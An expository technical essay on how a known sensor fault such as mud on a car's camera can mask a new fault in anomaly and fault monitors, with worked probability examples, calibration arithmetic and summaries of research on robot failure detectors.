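Suppose a monitor has recognised mud on a car's camera window, and the car is driving slowly to a car wash. On the way, another car's lidar burns a row of pixels in the same camera. The monitor's training data included no burned pixels, and mud already explains the strange image well. The alarm stays on and the report still reads "mud". Unlike the output of a camera and a lidar that both miss a deer, this report is correct but incomplete, which makes it easy to stop looking for other faults.

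### How the known fault hides the new one

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022) found that when an open-set classifier rejects an image as "unknown", it mostly reacts to the absence of familiar features. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, missing familiar features accounted for 6.2 points of a 7.5-point drop in the class score. The paper concludes that an image with both a familiar and a new object will score as familiar, but it doesn't test this case. Mud could hide a new fault in the same way, because it supplies all the features a mud detector responds to, whatever else is wrong with the image.

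An anomaly score can miss the new fault because the known one has already pushed the score past the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3, the muddy patches score 8 and the burned row scores 5. If the score of the whole image is the maximum over all patches, it is 8 both before and after the laser hits the camera. A score that adds up the departures would rise, but a monitor that reports only "alarm" or "no alarm" would give the same output because the alarm is already on. Cross-checks that look for the smallest set of faults also report only the mud if it accounts for every failed test.

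Software engineers face this problem when debugging. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding faulty code, cites two studies in which simultaneous faults interfered with each other, in 67 per cent of the programs in the first and 80 per cent in the second. In the second study, the extra faults made the methods only 2 per cent less effective at finding the first fault, but the remaining faults became harder to find as their number grew.

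### Explaining away

A calculation shows how an alarm loses its value as evidence for the new fault. Suppose a known fault is present in 1 per cent of drives and an unknown one in 0.1 per cent, independently of each other. Each fault triggers a general alarm with probability 0.9, and the alarm also goes off without a cause with probability 0.01. If these triggers act independently, as in the Noisy-OR model, the alarm goes off with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.901, when one fault is present and 0.9901 when both are. The table shows what to expect in a million drives.

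| Faults present | Drives | Drives with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 989,010 | 9,890 |
| Known only | 9,990 | 9,001 |
| Unknown only | 990 | 892 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The alarm goes off in 19,793 drives, and the unknown fault is present in 902 of them, or about 4.6 per cent. Once a mechanic or a classifier confirms the known fault, only the 9,011 drives in the second and fourth rows remain. The unknown fault is present in 10 of them, so its probability falls to about 0.11 per cent, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

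The inference is correct. The probability rises only from 0.1 per cent to 0.11 per cent because the known fault would very probably have set off the alarm anyway. The danger is in treating the low number as evidence that the second fault is absent, when the monitor provides no useful evidence about that fault.

If the faults are independent, this situation will be rare (10 drives in a million here). A shared cause makes it much more common. Suppose the known fault is mud, and 5 per cent of muddy cars also have a lens chipped by the gravel truck that splashed them. The alarm again adds very little, raising the probability of a chipped lens in a muddy car from 5 to about 5.5 per cent, but the monitor would now miss a fault in about one in 18 of these cars.

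### Scoring departures from the known fault

The first remedy is to compare the image with what a muddy camera normally produces. Engineers have recordings of mud, since it is a known fault, so they can fit a density model to them and use the score:

*s*(*x* | mud) = −log *p*(*x* | mud)

A distance works in the same way. Suppose clean images have two features centred on (0, 0), each with a spread of 1. Mud moves the centre to (8, 0) and widens the spread of the first feature to 2, because mud varies in thickness. An image with mud and burned pixels lies at (8, 5). Its distance from the clean centre is 9.4, and the distance for mud alone is 8, so both are far above a threshold of 3. If we instead measure from the mud centre in units of the mud's spread, the distance is 5 for the image with burned pixels and 0 for mud alone, so only the image with burned pixels triggers an alarm.

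The threshold also has to be set using recordings made through a muddy window. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* reports that a detector separated new objects from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.67. When the researchers blurred only the familiar objects, the AUROC fell to 0.54, because blurring made these look new as well. A threshold set on clean images would probably flag many familiar objects as new when the window is muddy.

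This remedy can't detect a second fault that looks like more mud. An image at (11, 0) is only 1.5 units from the mud centre, whether a thicker layer or something else put it there. The remedy also can't recover what the mud hides.

A related approach in image recognition looks for unfamiliar features directly. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats new features as observations that the familiar ones don't explain, and reports fewer missed anomalies as a result. A trained network gives small weights to features it doesn't need for telling the known classes apart, but those features may still reveal a new class. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the features both before and after the weights shrink them. Neither paper is about sensor faults.

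### Separate scores for sensors and regions

For images with several objects, *The Familiarity Hypothesis* recommends finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. Scoring each sensor and image region separately helps for the same reason. Mud in the lower left of the image then doesn't affect the score for the top, where the burned row is.

Separate scores need more calibration data than their maximum does. Three sensors with 12 regions each have 36 scores. To keep the total false-alarm rate below 1 per cent of drives, each score could use a level of 1/3,600, which requires at least 3,599 normal drives for conformal calibration. The maximum of all 36 scores needs only 99 drives, but a high score from mud would hide a lower score from a new fault.

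A compromise is to take the maximum over only the regions that the known fault doesn't affect. Leaving regions out can't raise the maximum, so the threshold from the 99 drives still limits false alarms, provided the remaining regions behave as they did in normal driving. Mud that scatters sunlight across the whole image would violate this condition.

*Simultaneous Sequential Detection of Multiple Interacting Faults* (2010) gives a theoretical reason for keeping some evidence separate. In its model, each of two subsystems has a private signal, and they share a third. A fault in the second subsystem can distort fault detection in the first through the shared signal, unless the second's private signal is strong enough to reveal the fault quickly. For a camera and a lidar, the shared signal could be the distance between their estimates of an obstacle's position, and a private signal could be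 a measurement of dirt on one sensor's window.

### An entry for the unknown fault

The monitor also needs a way to record symptoms that no known fault explains. In *Practical Model-Based Diagnosis with Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2013), a diagnosis may include an abnormal output, such as "noisy output" of a filter, even if no listed fault predicts it. An expert can decide later whether it is a new type of fault. Listed faults may get priority over such entries, which is sensible when both explain the same symptom. But if a monitor gave mud priority over every other symptom in the camera, the mud would again mask new faults.

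Like the "unknown failure mode" in a diagnostic graph, the entry needs its own test, here one that the known fault doesn't trigger. In the calculation above, suppose that after confirming the known fault, the monitor runs a second test that goes off with probability 0.901 if the unknown fault is present and 0.01 if it isn't. An alarm raises the probability of the unknown fault from 0.11 per cent to 9 per cent. An alarm from a third test with the same error rates would raise it to about 90 per cent, as long as its errors were independent of the second test's.

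A passed test can also be evidence of a fault. *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (2022) considers faults that compensate for one another, and requires every passed test to involve either no faulty component or at least two. Suppose a mechanic has confirmed that a camera is turned by one degree, but its obstacle positions still match the lidar's. The positions should differ, so the lidar has probably turned in the same direction. If a muddy camera detects no obstacle, there are no positions to compare, and the monitor should record the test as "not run" instead of "passed".

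### Testing again after a repair

The simplest way to check for a fault hidden by the mud is to wash the window and run the general alarm again. If the wash certainly removed the mud and the alarm still goes off, the probability of the unknown fault rises from 0.11 per cent to 9 per cent. If the alarm stays silent, the probability falls to about 0.01 per cent. These figures are correct only if false alarms in the two tests are independent, which they aren't if an odd billboard is still in view.

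If 5 per cent of washes leave enough mud on the window to trigger the alarm again, the probability of the unknown fault after a second alarm is only 1.8 per cent, because leftover mud is a much more likely explanation. Measuring directly how clean the window is would therefore make the second test far more informative.

A car that can't wash its camera thoroughly on a motorway can still leave the camera out of the comparisons. If the remaining comparison, between lidar and radar, also fails, the car has a reason to stop.

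### The order of the checks

A cascade that runs a classifier first and looks for anomalies only when the classifier finds nothing would miss the burned pixels, because the classifier does find something. A combined monitor should continue after the first successful diagnosis:

1. Anomaly detectors score every sensor and region, and the car slows down if a score crosses its threshold.
2. The classifier names any known faults and marks the sensors and regions they affect.
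3. The monitor scores those regions again with a model of the known fault, and keeps the normal thresholds for the others.
4. It repeats the cross-checks without the outputs that the known fault has made unreliable.
5. It reports the known fault and the "unknown" entry separately, and tests again after the repair.

Cross-checks should also run from the start, since the anomaly detectors in the first step would miss a turned lidar. Keeping detection separate from identification, as Antonante and colleagues recommend, also keeps the general alarm on after the system identifies the mud.

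### What each added detector costs

If any detector can raise the alarm, the combined false alarm rate is at least the highest of the separate rates and at most their sum. Suppose one drive in 1,000 has a fault and the existing detectors catch 80 per cent of these faults. A new detector that catches half of the rest finds one more fault per 10,000 drives. If it adds false alarms in 1 per cent of drives, it adds about 100 false alarms for each extra fault it finds.

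*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, a robot monitor that is an early example of such a pair. One detector measures whether the robot's planned movements change erratically from one moment to the next. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took about 14 seconds per answer, so this second detector was suitable only for slow failures.

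In simulated tests where most failures were slow, the first detector caught 44 per cent of the failures. The pair caught 93 per cent, with 7 per cent more false alarms. In a box-closing task with mostly erratic failures, the detectors had false alarm rates of 6 and 9 per cent separately and 13 per cent together, close to the sum. In a test with only 20 runs of a real robot pushing a chair, the pair caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, divides the work between the detectors in the same way.

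*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, FIPER, which requires two detectors to agree, one for unfamiliar camera images and one for uncertainty about the next movements. The researchers also tried the opposite rule. The results below are percentages averaged over five tasks.

| Alarm if | Threshold | Failed runs caught | False alarms in successful runs |
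|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors agree | Constant | 59 | 13 |
| Either goes off | Constant | 93 | 57 |
| Both detectors agree | Set for each moment | 91 | 35 |
| Either goes off | Set for each moment | 100 | 95 |

With a constant threshold, calibration limits each detector's false alarm rate to a chosen level *δ*. The combined rate is therefore at most *δ* when both detectors must agree to raise an alarm, and at most 2*δ* when either can raise one. The researchers used levels from 1 to 10 per cent, so the 57 per cent false alarm rate is far above the limit. One reason is that the successful runs included changed objects and starting positions, which the limit doesn't cover.

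The newest of these monitors, ReAP, returns to the "either" rule. Liu and colleagues found that combining its two detectors made alarms come earlier on average in all four simulated settings. Balanced accuracy improved in three settings and fell slightly in the fourth, from 79.5 per cent with the better detector alone to 78.5 per cent with both.

These results don't show how well the monitors would find a second fault, because each experiment scores a run only by its first alarm. Also, if mud kept one detector permanently on, the "either" rule would alarm constantly and the "both" rule would depend entirely on the other detector.

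### Tests with a known and a withheld fault together

No published experiment appears to give a perception monitor a sensor fault from its training data and one withheld from training at the same time. Standard test designs often exclude this case. Li and colleagues, for example, give every sample one label, either a known state or an unknown fault. One experiment in *Redefining Normal* (2024) counts training images as normal if they contain any normal object, even if an abnormal one is in the background, so a detector trained on them learns to overlook the abnormal object. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) criticises computer vision research more generally for concentrating on a single type of novelty, and offers a set of wildlife photographs that includes several types.

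The closest test uses ordinary images. In *Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise two properties of an image, such as the shape and colour of a digit, with a separate confidence score for each. They withheld some shapes and some colours from training. In the test, half the images with an unfamiliar shape had a familiar colour. The table shows how well the simplest method detected that a property was unfamiliar (AUROC in per cent).

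| Combinations in training | Digit shape | Digit colour | Object type | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.9 | 85.0 | 67.4 | 97.3 |
| Two colours per shape or object | 57.4 | 81.8 | 53.9 | 93.9 |
| One colour per shape or object | 48.6 | 74.4 | 52.2 | 95.7 |

When every digit had its own colour in training, the network learned to rely on the colour. An unfamiliar shape in a familiar colour then still got a high confidence score, the same kind of masking as with the mud. Training a completely separate network for each property didn't help, since the result for shape was still 48.5 per cent. Separate scores for the camera and the lidar could fail in the same way if their faults mostly occurred together in the training data.

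The experiment doesn't test whether one fault can physically hide another, because a digit's colour doesn't cover its shape as mud can cover burned pixels. Researchers could test both effects with the same four sets of recordings used to measure interactions (clean, mud, burned pixels, both), but keep all burned pixels out of training and calibration. The mud-only set is needed because a monitor that added "unknown" to every muddy image would otherwise seem to find every hidden fault. The difference in detection between the burned-pixel set and the combined set, at the same false alarm rate, would show how much the mud hides.
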